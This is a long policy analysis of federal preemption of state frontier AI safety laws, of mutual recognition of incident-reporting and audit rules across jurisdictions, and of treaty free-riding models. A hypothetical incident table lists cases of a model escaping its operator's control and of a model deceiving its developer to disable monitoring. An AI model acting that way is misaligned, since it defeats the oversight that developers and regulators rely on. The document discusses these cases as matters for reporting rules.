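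Section 9 is broader than the June draft because it has no end date. It also protects every AI developer, even those whose models are trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a state could not require a catastrophic-risk report from a company that has no federal duty to write one. The section would take effect on enactment, but developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. If it displaces SB 53, California's framework duty would lapse before the federal one began.

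Another provision of the bill would shield licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, under both state and federal law, except federal claims for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Bullock warns that auditors who depend on developers for their fees will compete by demanding less of them, and regards the uncertain prospect of lawsuits as one of the few restraints on these auditors. The bill would remove most of that restraint and rely instead on the threat of losing a license.

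The word "new" is the hardest to interpret because the bill does not define it. It could mean laws that states pass after the act, or duties that go beyond the federal ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* from July says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. On that reading, the clause covers existing state laws and "new" has almost no effect.

On November 19 Trahan published another summary, which replaces the clause with a floor. The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The revised version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

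Trahan had not released a full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the July bill in November and a vote by the full House in December, but no hearing seems to have been held. In late November he still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress meets on January 3, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). After that date a federal floor becomes more likely. Representative Ted Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, would reject a bill that sets a ceiling and is drafting his own bill to set a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

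### Two state laws under each clause

Illinois's yearly audit duty starts in January 2028. In this hypothetical example, Massachusetts passes a stricter law that year. Large developers there would need an audit every three months by a state-appointed auditor. They could not release a frontier model until the auditor had certified it, and they would have to be able to shut down any released model within an hour. The table assumes that Congress enacted the clause in January 2027.

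| State duty | June draft | Section 9 | November floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: yearly audit | Mostly unenforceable until January 2030 | Depends on the meaning of "new" | Depends on what a court compares |
| Massachusetts: audit every three months | Mostly barred until January 2030 | Barred | Probably survives |
| Massachusetts: certificate before release | Barred until January 2030 | Barred | Probably survives, with a risk of implied preemption |
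| Massachusetts: one-hour shutdown | Probably survives | Probably survives | Survives |

The June draft would preempt most of Illinois's audit duty, because most of what the auditor would examine happens before a model's release. Federal audits every six months would replace it. If Congress let the act expire in January 2030, Illinois could begin enforcing its own law two years late. Massachusetts might try to defend its certificate requirement as a rule about releasing models, but that kind of argument failed in *Harris*. The state's shutdown rule applies after deployment, so it would probably remain in force unless a developer could comply only by changing how it trains its models.

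**Section 9.** The clause clearly covers the subject of Illinois's audit. If "new" refers to time, the law survives because Governor JB Pritzker signed it before Congress acted, although a developer could reply that a duty starting in 2028 is new in 2028. If "new" refers to content, most of the audit duty survives because the federal audit closely resembles it, down to the ban on financial ties and the 30-day deadline for publishing a summary. Illinois would be adding a requirement only for companies that are large under state law but not under the federal bill, such as one with $600 million in yearly revenue and less than $1 billion of AI spending over three years. If a court follows Trahan's July summary, the whole audit duty falls.

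Massachusetts's audit and certificate would be new on any reading, and Section 9 mentions certification as a condition of release. But the clause does not cover a shutdown requirement, which isn't about transparency, auditing or reporting. A developer could argue that the federal emergency powers rule out state shutdown requirements, but that argument looks weak because the bill makes those powers exclusive only among federal officials. Massachusetts could also require the quarterly audits from any company that wants to sell AI to the state government, since Section 9 does not restrict purchasing.

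Whether Illinois's law is "more protective" depends on what a court compares. The federal act is stronger as a whole, because it licenses verifiers and requires more frequent reports from the largest developers. But if the court compares individual duties, Illinois's law is stronger for the $600 million company and roughly equal for others. As far as is known, Trahan's summary doesn't settle what happens to a state law that is only equally protective.

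Massachusetts's quarterly audits look more protective, but a developer could argue that giving more outsiders access to its systems makes theft more likely. A developer could also challenge the certificate as an obstacle to federal law, as in *Geier*. The July bill measures safety by weighing a model's benefits against its risks, so the developer could claim that Massachusetts was blocking a model that had passed the federal test. A floor clause should therefore state that a state duty is not an obstacle to the federal act merely because it is stricter.

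If the statute names no one to judge whether a state law is more protective, the courts will decide. A developer would sue to block the state law, or raise preemption as a defense when the state sued. Different courts could reach different answers, and a final ruling could take years. Courts might not resolve doubts in the state's favor. The Supreme Court has traditionally presumed that Congress does not mean to displace states' ordinary powers, but in 2016 it declined to apply that presumption to a statute with an express preemption clause.

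Congress could give the decision to the Commerce Department instead. That would be quicker and draw on more technical knowledge, but it would also let an administration opposed to state AI laws rule on them.

### The case for one rulebook and the replies

Industry's main argument is the cost of following fifty sets of rules. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that Wagener attributes to faster AI adoption, not savings on compliance. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also concerns state AI laws in general, of which Wagener counted 131 enacted in 2025, so it provides very little evidence about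 three similar frontier laws.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a more concrete case against conflicting state laws at a Washington conference on December 1, as Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He argued that some states require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do so, and that such conflicts are expensive for small businesses, some of which might leave a state altogether. These are good objections to conflicting online safety laws but weaker ones to frontier laws, whose most expensive duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. A developer can meet several reporting deadlines by following the shortest, and some state laws let it satisfy certain duties by following federal rules. Duplicate audits are a better example for industry, because each one takes staff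 time and lets more people see sensitive systems.

OpenAI seems willing to accept what the state laws require. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states.

Bullock wants Congress to displace state AI laws only where it replaces them with federal rules on the same subject. A federal audit regime, for example, would displace state audit duties but leave other state AI laws alone. Federal rules could improve on state ones because the Commerce Department could set minimum standards, whereas xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that covers the required topics only in general terms. Bullock worries more about blocking future state laws. Risks will grow as models improve, and states have found it much easier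 than Congress to pass AI laws, so a broad freeze on state legislation could leave the country with rules designed for 2026.

Supporters of broader preemption can answer that states would recreate the patchwork of state rules by relabeling them, much as California tried to recast a slaughterhouse rule as a sales rule. *Harris* suggests that courts can deal with such attempts. Section 9 covers nearly the same subjects as Bullock's approach but protects a different set of companies. Because it has no end date, it could lock in the 2026 rules for longer than the June draft would have.

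The states' case rests on how fast AI changes. On June 16, 203 legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress against the June freeze. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among them. They warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge many kinds of state measures in court. At the December conference, one signatory, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind HB 286, said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" and called the states "laboratories of democracy".

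One reply to the laboratory argument, published in Lawfare, is that early rules can do lasting damage by entrenching the companies best able to comply and discouraging new ones. The thresholds in frontier laws reduce that danger. A more serious problem with treating these laws as experiments is that a developer regulated by California may well change its practices everywhere, which leaves no other state as a comparison. Letting states act first is better defended as insurance, because one capable legislature can respond to a new danger while Congress is deadlocked.

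Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Section 9 covers little else, so this weakens the objection to it. Section 9 would still block the safety plan and incident reports that Fiefia wants to propose again in Utah, but the child protection plan in the same bill would probably survive.

Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, said at the conference that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. This may be the most workable answer offered there. If the federal rule were that strong, states would have less reason to add to it, and industry would get most of the uniformity it wants without a federal ceiling on state protections. None of the three panelists expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

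### Two older ways to let states be stricter

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on common air pollutants. Each state has up to three years to submit a plan for meeting a new limit, and it chooses which local sources to restrict. If a state submits no plan, or does not correct one the EPA rejects, the EPA must write a federal plan within two years. The federal plan binds polluters directly, which avoids the problem in *Printz*. States may generally set stricter rules for factories and power plants.

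Cars are different because manufacturers sell the same models nationwide. The act bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but California can obtain a waiver because it regulated these emissions before the federal government did. California must determine that its standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones. The EPA must grant the waiver unless that determination is arbitrary, California has no compelling need for its own standards, or the standards are technically unworkable. Other states may adopt California's standards only if they copy them exactly. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules.

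The waiver process also sets out how state and federal standards are compared, which Trahan's floor leaves open. The state first compares its standards as a whole with the federal ones, and the federal agency can disagree only on narrow grounds. The EPA has granted more than 100 waivers and related approvals, but the system has become less dependable as the parties have divided over climate policy. The EPA refused a waiver for greenhouse gas standards in 2008 and granted it in 2009. It withdrew part of another in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions of Congress revoking three more, and California and ten other states sued.

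**Workplace safety.** Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a state that wants to regulate a hazard already covered by a federal standard needs federal approval for its plan. The plan must be "at least as effective" as the federal program in both standards and enforcement. The Labor Department decides whether the plan qualifies, pays up to half its cost, monitors the results and can withdraw approval. Twenty-one states and Puerto Rico run plans covering private employers, and federal inspectors enforce the standards elsewhere.

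The approval requirement can prevent states without an approved plan from setting stricter rules than the federal government. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Illinois could not enforce its own, stricter training rules for hazardous waste workers because it had no approved plan. The threat of losing approval can also push a lagging state to meet federal standards. In 2022 the Labor Department proposed revoking approval of Arizona's plan for failing to keep up with those standards, and it dropped the proposal the following year after Arizona made changes.

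Congress could adapt either model to frontier AI, but it should not copy the requirement that a state show special local need. Under the workplace law, a state can set a stricter standard for products sold across state lines only if "compelling local conditions" require it. Smog gives Los Angeles a special local need, but the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon is much the same in every state. California could argue that it has a special interest because so many developers are based there, but Illinois would have little basis for such a claim.

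The vehicle model probably suits frontier developers better, since they, like carmakers, sell one product nationwide. Congress could set a federal floor, let California go further, and allow other states to adopt California's text without changes. New York and Illinois have already copied most of it voluntarily. The statute could protect this arrangement from changes of administration by keeping California's rule in force unless a court found it less protective than the federal one.

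## Accepting compliance with another jurisdiction's rules

Congress can set common rules for American states, but the United States, the European Union and Japan have no legislature above them. They can still spare companies from duplicate requirements if each accepts compliance with another's rules as compliance with its own. Officials use the word "recognition" for several arrangements that leave the accepting government with very different amounts of control.

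### Four kinds of acceptance

Under the most generous arrangement, a country accepts compliance with foreign rules in place of compliance with its own. Germany once required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol, which kept out Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur of 15% to 20%. In 1979 the European Court of Justice held that a product lawfully made and sold in one member state should generally have access to the others. A country can refuse only for a pressing reason such as public health, and the court rejected Germany's public health argument that weak drinks accustom people to alcohol.

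Governments can also keep their own rules but accept each other's tests, inspections or certificates. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to do this for several kinds of product, including medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration insisted on assessing each European inspectorate first, and did not finish until July 2019. The part of the agreement on electrical safety never came into operation.

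An equivalence decision is unilateral. A government finds that another jurisdiction's rules achieve enough to substitute for its own, often without asking for the same recognition in return, and it can usually withdraw the finding.

A statute can contain a deemed-compliance clause, which lets a company satisfy a particular duty by obeying a different law. The company decides whether to use the clause.

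Suppose Japan required frontier developers to test whether their models help with biological weapons, and a San Francisco developer wanted to sell there. If Japan accepted California's rules in place of its own, the developer could skip the test, because California's SB 53 doesn't prescribe one. If Japan accepted American test results but not American rules, the developer would still need to pass the Japanese test but could hire an American laboratory to run it. Under an equivalence decision, a Japanese minister would judge whether American law was good enough and could later reverse that judgment. Under a deemed-compliance clause, the developer could choose to comply with either the Japanese duty or a foreign one named in the clause.

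Recognition is safer when both jurisdictions already share a minimum standard, and frontier AI has none. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites China's aviation law, which recognizes foreign certificates for aircraft and crew if the foreign requirements meet the minimum set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency.

### The clauses in California, New York and Illinois

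California, New York and Illinois all wrote deemed-compliance clauses into their frontier AI laws before there was any federal law to comply with. These clauses let developers meet state requirements by complying with federal standards, but not by complying with another state's law. A developer that reports an incident to California still has to report it to New York and Illinois, although the three states define incidents in nearly identical terms.

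Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document must set incident reporting requirements that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Once the office has designated a document, a developer can declare that it intends to follow the federal standard. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting section to the extent that it meets that standard.

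If a developer chooses to comply with the federal standard instead of California's and then breaks it, the developer also breaks California law. Without that provision, a developer could choose the federal standard, ignore it, and answer only to a federal enforcer that might be understaffed or unwilling to act. California's attorney general would have no case, because the state requirement would no longer apply to the developer.

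The same provision can make voluntary federal standards binding. The office may designate a federal guidance document, and if a developer declares that it will follow that document instead of California's rule, state law requires it to do what the federal government only recommended. The developer can revoke its declaration, but California's rule then applies again.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
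|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates the federal standard | Office of Emergency Services, which may do so by regulation | Office in the Department of Financial Services, which may do so by regulation | State emergency management agency, which must do so on its website after consulting the attorney general |
| What the federal standard must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, ways of managing catastrophic risk, and outside audits |
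| Which state duty the developer then satisfies | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | "This Act" |
| Whether the state gets a copy of each report | Not required | Required, at the same time as the federal report | Not required |

The requirement to provide copies in the New York State Senate's text is a valuable addition. California, by contrast, can designate a federal rule under which it receives nothing, so its attorney general might have to enforce a reporting duty without seeing the reports.

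The Illinois clause offers developers more, but its conditions are harder to meet. A federal law that covered only incident reporting, however strict, could qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois, which requires the law to meet all of its conditions. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) interprets the Illinois clause as covering the safety framework, the audit and incident reports. Read literally, the clause's reference to "this Act" also includes the whistleblower protections, which the federal law doesn't have to match. A court could use the words "to the extent" to exclude those protections, since a developer that meets a federal audit rule hasn't met any federal standard on whistleblowers.

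The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably meet Illinois's conditions for incident reporting, since it matches the 72-hour deadline and covers more thefts of model weights. Its audits fit Illinois's conditions less well, because some companies that count as large under Illinois law would have no federal audit to submit in place of the state one.

Morrison Foerster also argue that the clauses make implied preemption less likely. This seems right, because a court has less reason to find that a state is obstructing federal policy if the state lets companies follow the federal rule instead. But that protection is much weaker if the state agency refuses to designate the federal rule, and the clauses offer no protection against a statute that expressly displaces state law. If Congress set a minimum standard, the clauses would still help companies avoid duplicate reports.

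The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) contains a much looser version. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill, which is separate from SB 315, in February. It would protect a developer from liability for a disaster that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, unless the developer had caused it intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it, and publish a report on the model. A developer that already had a similar protocol could instead agree to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or sign a testing agreement with a federal agency.

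The Illinois bill would also accept compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework, without an official first deciding which frameworks were similar enough. A testing agreement would have to give the agency access to models and let it publish results, but would not have to make the developer fix problems the tests found. A developer could therefore gain protection from lawsuits by accepting weaker duties than the ones it avoided.

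### Testing equivalence on incident reports

Incident reporting is the only subject that all three enacted clauses cover, and its rules are harder to compare than they appear from the deadlines alone. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and its voluntary code sets deadlines of 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

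The five hypothetical incidents below each involve a frontier model that the developer already sells in all three places. None poses an imminent risk to life by the time the developer learns of it, so the states' 24-hour rule doesn't apply.

| Incident | New York | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | No report | 5 days |
| The model carries out a cyberattack that permanently damages a power grid, costing $200 million but injuring nobody | No report | No report | 2 days |
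| The model escapes its operator's control and causes one death | 72 hours | 15 days | 10 days |
| The model malfunctions and gives a hospital the wrong dose for a patient, who dies | No report | No report | 10 days |
| The model deceives its developer to disable monitoring, which materially increases catastrophic risk, but nobody is hurt | 72 hours | 15 days | Probably no report |

New York would learn of two of the five incidents, both within three days. The EU would learn of four, but might wait ten days for two of them. The state definitions exclude the power grid attack because it injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion, and the hospital death because the model made an error but did not escape anyone's control.

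New York's reporting rule is stricter than California's, since the definitions match and the deadline is shorter. Neither can be ranked against the EU's. The EU rule would fail a strict comparison with California's mainly because it probably doesn't cover a model that deceives its developer, though it may also miss minor injuries from a loss of control. Compared with New York's rule, it would also fail on the deadline for reporting a death.

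The reporting periods also start at different points. New York's 72 hours can begin when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, while California's period runs from "discovering" the incident. Suppose a developer has good evidence on day 1 but confirms the incident only on day 20. New York's report is due on day 4. If a court decided that discovery meant confirmation, California's would not be due until day 35.

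Rules with the same reporting deadline can still differ in what developers must report and to whom, as the changes to New York's act show. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the original act, which also had a 72-hour deadline but covered more incidents, including unauthorized access to model weights that suggested a danger of critical harm. Developers would have reported to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The 2026 amendment kept the 72-hour deadline, narrowed the definition of a reportable incident and moved the reports to the Department of Financial Services.

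A government that accepts reports filed in another jurisdiction still needs the information in them. California's agencies may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the statute doesn't mention foreign regulators. If the EU accepted a report to California in place of one made to the EU, its officials might never see it. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include the EU's AI Office.

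The statutes also leave open how a state should weigh a rule that is better in some respects and worse in others. A federal rule might allow 96 hours for reporting but cover every theft of model weights. It would fail New York's test if compared item by item, even though governments would probably learn more under it. The word "substantially" gives the office some discretion, but a developer or a political opponent could challenge whichever method of comparison it used.

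A drafter could reduce that uncertainty by listing the requirements that a foreign or federal rule must match, such as the types of incident covered, the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, and a copy of the report for the accepting government. The regulator could judge the remaining requirements as a whole. An extra day to report an ordinary incident matters much less than a theft that is never reported.

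### An organization that certifies countries

If jurisdictions assess each other's rules separately, the work grows quickly as more join. Ten jurisdictions would need to make 90 equivalence decisions, whereas a common certifier would need to assess only ten regimes.

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. Before certifying a country, it would check whether the country had adopted the common standards and could enforce them. National regulators would still oversee their own companies, so the United States and China would not have to let international inspectors into their leading laboratories. Smaller countries could ask the organization to monitor companies for them.

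One version of the standards would require a license for developing and deploying any model trained with more than about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American states' threshold. The companies that train such models would also need licenses, as would data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data center could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.

Members would enforce certification through national trade laws. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export chips to those jurisdictions. In the strongest version, a country would have to adopt these restrictions to get its own certificate.

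That last condition is meant to solve a common problem with treaties. Punishing a violator is costly, so each member would prefer to leave it to the others. Here the restrictions would apply automatically, and a member that wanted to avoid imposing them would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances also restricts trade with outsiders. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that a few major players could start the system and let the trade rules draw in others.

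The proposal concedes that if one large market left, others might follow, and the trade restrictions could collapse. It also concedes that the major powers have less in common on AI than on aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons, and that some might use the organization to learn about rivals' technology.

Even the standards could reveal a company's secrets. If a company found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, the compute threshold should also fall to a tenth. But explaining the change would tell competitors that the breakthrough existed. One proposal is for a government to recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, though its proponents accept that other countries would find this less persuasive.

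The import ban looks like the weakest part. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but they can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to write a car's software. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, but the difficulty has grown since 2023 as more companies use AI in ordinary work. A ban that applied throughout supply chains might cover a large share of world trade. It would also be very hard to apply to the United States if it stayed out, because members would have to ban goods made with American models, probably including many of their own companies' products.

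Such a ban would also invite challenges under World Trade Organization rules, although members could argue that they needed it to protect health or security. A regime based only on chips, like the one Belfield proposed, avoids having to trace AI through supply chains, but it depends on the few governments that control chip exports.

### What the testing institutes have built

No international body has the power to certify frontier AI regimes, but governments have started to work together on testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an informal International Network of AI Safety Institutes that coordinates evaluations and runs joint tests. The network was established in 2024 and later renamed the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. In the first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model.

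The network can't license a model or certify a country, and its members do not appear to have agreed to accept one another's results in place of their own legal requirements. Before they could do so, they would need more uniform tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) finds that the lack of standard evaluation methods makes safety evidence hard to verify or reproduce. Two institutes can reach different conclusions about the same model because one gave it better tools or more attempts at each task. An agreement to accept results would therefore have to specify the model version, the tools, the testing effort, and which later changes to the model make a result out of date.

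*Frontier AI Auditing* identified specialist private testing organizations only in the United States and Britain, so most other countries would have to accept foreign results or train their own testers.

Many governments also lack a reporting system that others could accept. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in China, examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August. It found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Cross-border exchange of risk information was another particularly clear gap.

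### Data transfers: a court overrules the grant

The European Commission can declare that another country protects personal data adequately, which lets companies send data there without further safeguards. In 2000 it accepted Safe Harbor, a program in which American companies promised to follow a set of privacy principles. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems complained about Facebook's data transfers. The Court of Justice struck down the Commission's decision in October 2015, ruling that foreign protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's.

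The Commission accepted a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. The court struck that down too, in July 2020. It found that American law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary, and that the official who handled Europeans' complaints was not an adequate substitute for an independent court. More than 5,000 companies had joined Privacy Shield, and the judgment gave them no transition period. Many turned to standard contracts, but in 2023 Ireland's data regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transfers it had continued to make under such contracts.

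President Biden responded to the second judgment with an executive order in October 2022 that limited surveillance and created a new body to review complaints. The Commission issued its third adequacy decision in July 2023. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025, but assessed American law as it stood in 2023. Philippe Latombe, the French legislator who brought the challenge, appealed the following month.

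The Commission twice accepted assurances that judges later found inadequate, and companies bore much of the cost. The third arrangement still relies partly on an executive order, which a president can revoke without Congress. An equivalence decision on frontier AI would have the same weakness if it relied on voluntary testing agreements, so the accepting government should give statutory duties much more weight than such agreements.

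### Swiss shares: a government withholds the renewal

Switzerland's stock exchanges lost their recognition for a different reason, the lack of progress on a broader treaty about Switzerland's relationship with the EU. Since 2018, EU law has required investment firms to trade many shares on exchanges in the EU or on foreign exchanges that the Commission considers equivalent. The Commission recognized the Swiss exchanges in December 2017, but only for a year. It set no time limit for exchanges in the United States, Hong Kong and Australia. The Commission openly linked renewal for the Swiss exchanges to progress on the treaty, and after one six-month extension, it let their recognition lapse on June 30, 2019.

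The Commission was using access to the EU market as leverage in another negotiation, although Swiss exchange rules had not become weaker. The next day Switzerland barred EU exchanges from trading Swiss shares, a countermeasure it had already prepared. The EU requirement did not apply to shares that had no regular trading in the EU, so European firms could keep trading Swiss shares in Zurich, and EU exchanges lost that business. In 2024 the EU narrowed its rule to exclude Swiss shares, and Switzerland lifted its ban in 2025.

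Frontier developers could face similar pressure if they relied on an EU equivalence decision. The Commission might delay renewal during a tariff dispute, and the US government could respond by restricting what American developers tell European regulators. Switzerland's countermeasure worked because Swiss shares could trade in Zurich instead, but a developer barred from the EU market would have no such alternative for serving its European customers.

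### Granting, monitoring and withdrawing recognition

Before granting recognition, a regulator should check how both laws would apply to several realistic incidents, as in the five cases above. It should then look at enforcement, including staff numbers, inspections and penalties. New York and Illinois have no enforcement record yet, so a trial year would be sensible, during which companies would comply with both sets of rules and the regulators would compare what each learned.

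Recognition can cover only part of a law. A government could accept a safety framework written for California but still require its own incident reports. This also limits the harm from mistakes, since the regulator can withdraw recognition of one part and leave the rest in place.

To monitor compliance, the accepting government needs copies of incident reports and advance notice of changes in the other jurisdiction's law. It should also make some checks of its own. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries can enforce international safety standards, even though the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization also audits them.

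A foreign government would find it difficult to rely on Illinois's audits because the state itself may see only part of each report. SB 315 requires developers to send the agency and the attorney general a redacted copy, and any access those offices request is also subject to redactions. A recognition agreement could require the auditor to show the full report to a few cleared officials from each jurisdiction, on the developer's premises if necessary.

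A jurisdiction should withdraw recognition only on listed grounds, such as a weakened law, a failure to enforce it or a refusal to share information. This would make recognition harder to use as leverage in an unrelated dispute, particularly if a court could review the withdrawal. A fixed expiry date also forces a review. The European Commission set a four-year term when it first recognized Britain's data protection law in 2021, which gave companies far more certainty than Switzerland's one-year term.

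The three state laws have few provisions on withdrawing recognition, and none gives developers a transition period. California and New York must revoke a designation when the federal standard no longer qualifies, and Illinois must update its guidance. Developers could return to state incident reporting almost immediately, since only the form and recipient would change, but they would need months to arrange a new audit. The regulator should be able to suspend recognition at once if continued reliance would be dangerous, and hold a hearing soon afterward.

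### Choosing the most lenient certifier

Recognition can also weaken standards by giving developers a choice of certifiers. Suppose a developer's safeguards are inadequate, and each certifier has a 10% chance of wrongly approving them. If the developer can secretly approach five certifiers whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Certifiers who want repeat business also have an incentive to become more lenient.

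EU medical device rules gave manufacturers this kind of choice. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse used a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, whose inspectors announced their visits in advance. The company hid that it was filling breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone, and the certificate let it sell them across the EU until French authorities stopped it in 2010. There is no clear evidence that the company chose TÜV for its leniency, but the other member states had relied on a certifier whose checks failed to uncover the fraud.

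A regulator could assign certifiers to developers and pay the certifiers from a common fund, which would remove most of their incentive to please developers. If developers still choose their own certifiers, they should have to disclose every application, and certifiers should record refusals in a shared register so that other certifiers can see them. A government that accepts a certificate should also keep the right to retest the model, especially when the developer has switched certifiers after a refusal.

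## How much an opt-out costs the others

When a government stays outside a common rule, people in other countries share the risk, because a catastrophe that starts with one developer could spread across borders. How much they are exposed depends on how countries' precautions combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes several ways this can work. Contributions may add up. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets, as when a flood wall around a town is only as good as its lowest section. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

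Frontier AI has examples of each. Accidents roughly add up. If five developers might each lose control of a model, a careful one removes its own share of the danger whatever the others do. Misuse is closer to a weakest link. If five models could help someone make a pathogen and four of them refuse, that person will use the fifth. Safety research is often best-shot, since one government's institute can develop a reliable test for deceptive models and publish it for everyone. A drafter could therefore let a country out of a joint research fund with fairly little harm to the others, but should be much more reluctant to let it out of safeguards against misuse.

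In theory, people free-ride least under a weakest-link rule and most under a best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this. Under a weakest-link rule, anyone who slacks lowers the total for everyone, including themselves, whereas under a best-shot rule each person can wait for somebody else to act. This is mildly encouraging for rules against misuse, but a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated won't expect to lose anything by slacking. Once one developer is exempt, the others also gain little by being more careful than it is, so they have less reason to pay for safeguards.

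### Five developers and one exemption

Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and common rules cut that to 0.5%. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) If the developers' failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is one minus the chance that all five avoid it:

Total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

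With one developer exempt, this is 1 − 0.98 × 0.995^4, or 3.9%.

| Developers following the rules | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 2.5% | 22% |
| Four, with one exempt | 3.9% | 33% |
| Two, after two more move to the exempt jurisdiction | 6.8% | 51% |
| None | 9.6% | 64% |

The rules remove 7.1 percentage points of yearly risk if everyone follows them. A single exemption eliminates about a fifth of that reduction. If two more developers then move to the exempt jurisdiction, the loss rises to about three fifths, so the moves cause most of the loss in this example.

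The four remaining developers could make up for one exemption if each cut its own risk from 0.5% to about 0.12%. With three developers exempt, the other two could not compensate, because the total risk would be 5.9% even if those two posed none.

The calculation assumes that each developer's risk stays constant, that the rules work equally well for all developers, and that a developer's risk returns to 2% as soon as it leaves. It also assumes that failures are independent. This last assumption matters most and is probably wrong to some extent, because developers use similar training methods and safeguards and could share the same hidden flaw. At the opposite extreme, any problem that defeated a regulated developer's safeguards would defeat every other developer's too. The total risk would then equal the highest individual risk, which is 0.5% if everyone follows the rules and 2% if anyone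 doesn't. That total is lower than in the table, but a single exemption cancels the whole benefit of the rules, as in the weakest-link case.

Competition could also raise the risk from the other developers. If the exempt company released models sooner and the other four hurried to keep up, the risk from each of them might rise from 0.5% to 0.8%. The total risk would then be 5.1%, although only one company was exempt.

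### Why a treaty may stop at four members

When governments decide whether to join, each would prefer the others to do the work. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) analyzes this problem for environmental treaties. In a simple version, there are ten identical countries. A country that complies loses 3.5 but gives all ten countries, including itself, a benefit of 1. If *z* countries comply, each of them ends up with *z* − 3.5 and each of the others gets *z*.

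1. No country complies alone, because it would pay 3.5 for a benefit of 1.
2. The countries that sign a treaty choose together what to do. Three signatories would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 by complying, so they wouldn't bother. Four would each get 0.5, so they would.
3. None of the four wants to leave. If one did, the other three would stop complying and it would get nothing instead of 0.5.
4. No fifth country wants to join. It gets 4 by staying outside, and would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining.

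The treaty therefore stops at four members, and each of the six outsiders gains eight times as much as each member. The ten countries gain 26 in total. If all ten complied, each would gain 6.5, for a total of 65, and even the outsiders would be better off than they are now. But full compliance would not last, because a country that left while the other nine continued to comply would gain 9.

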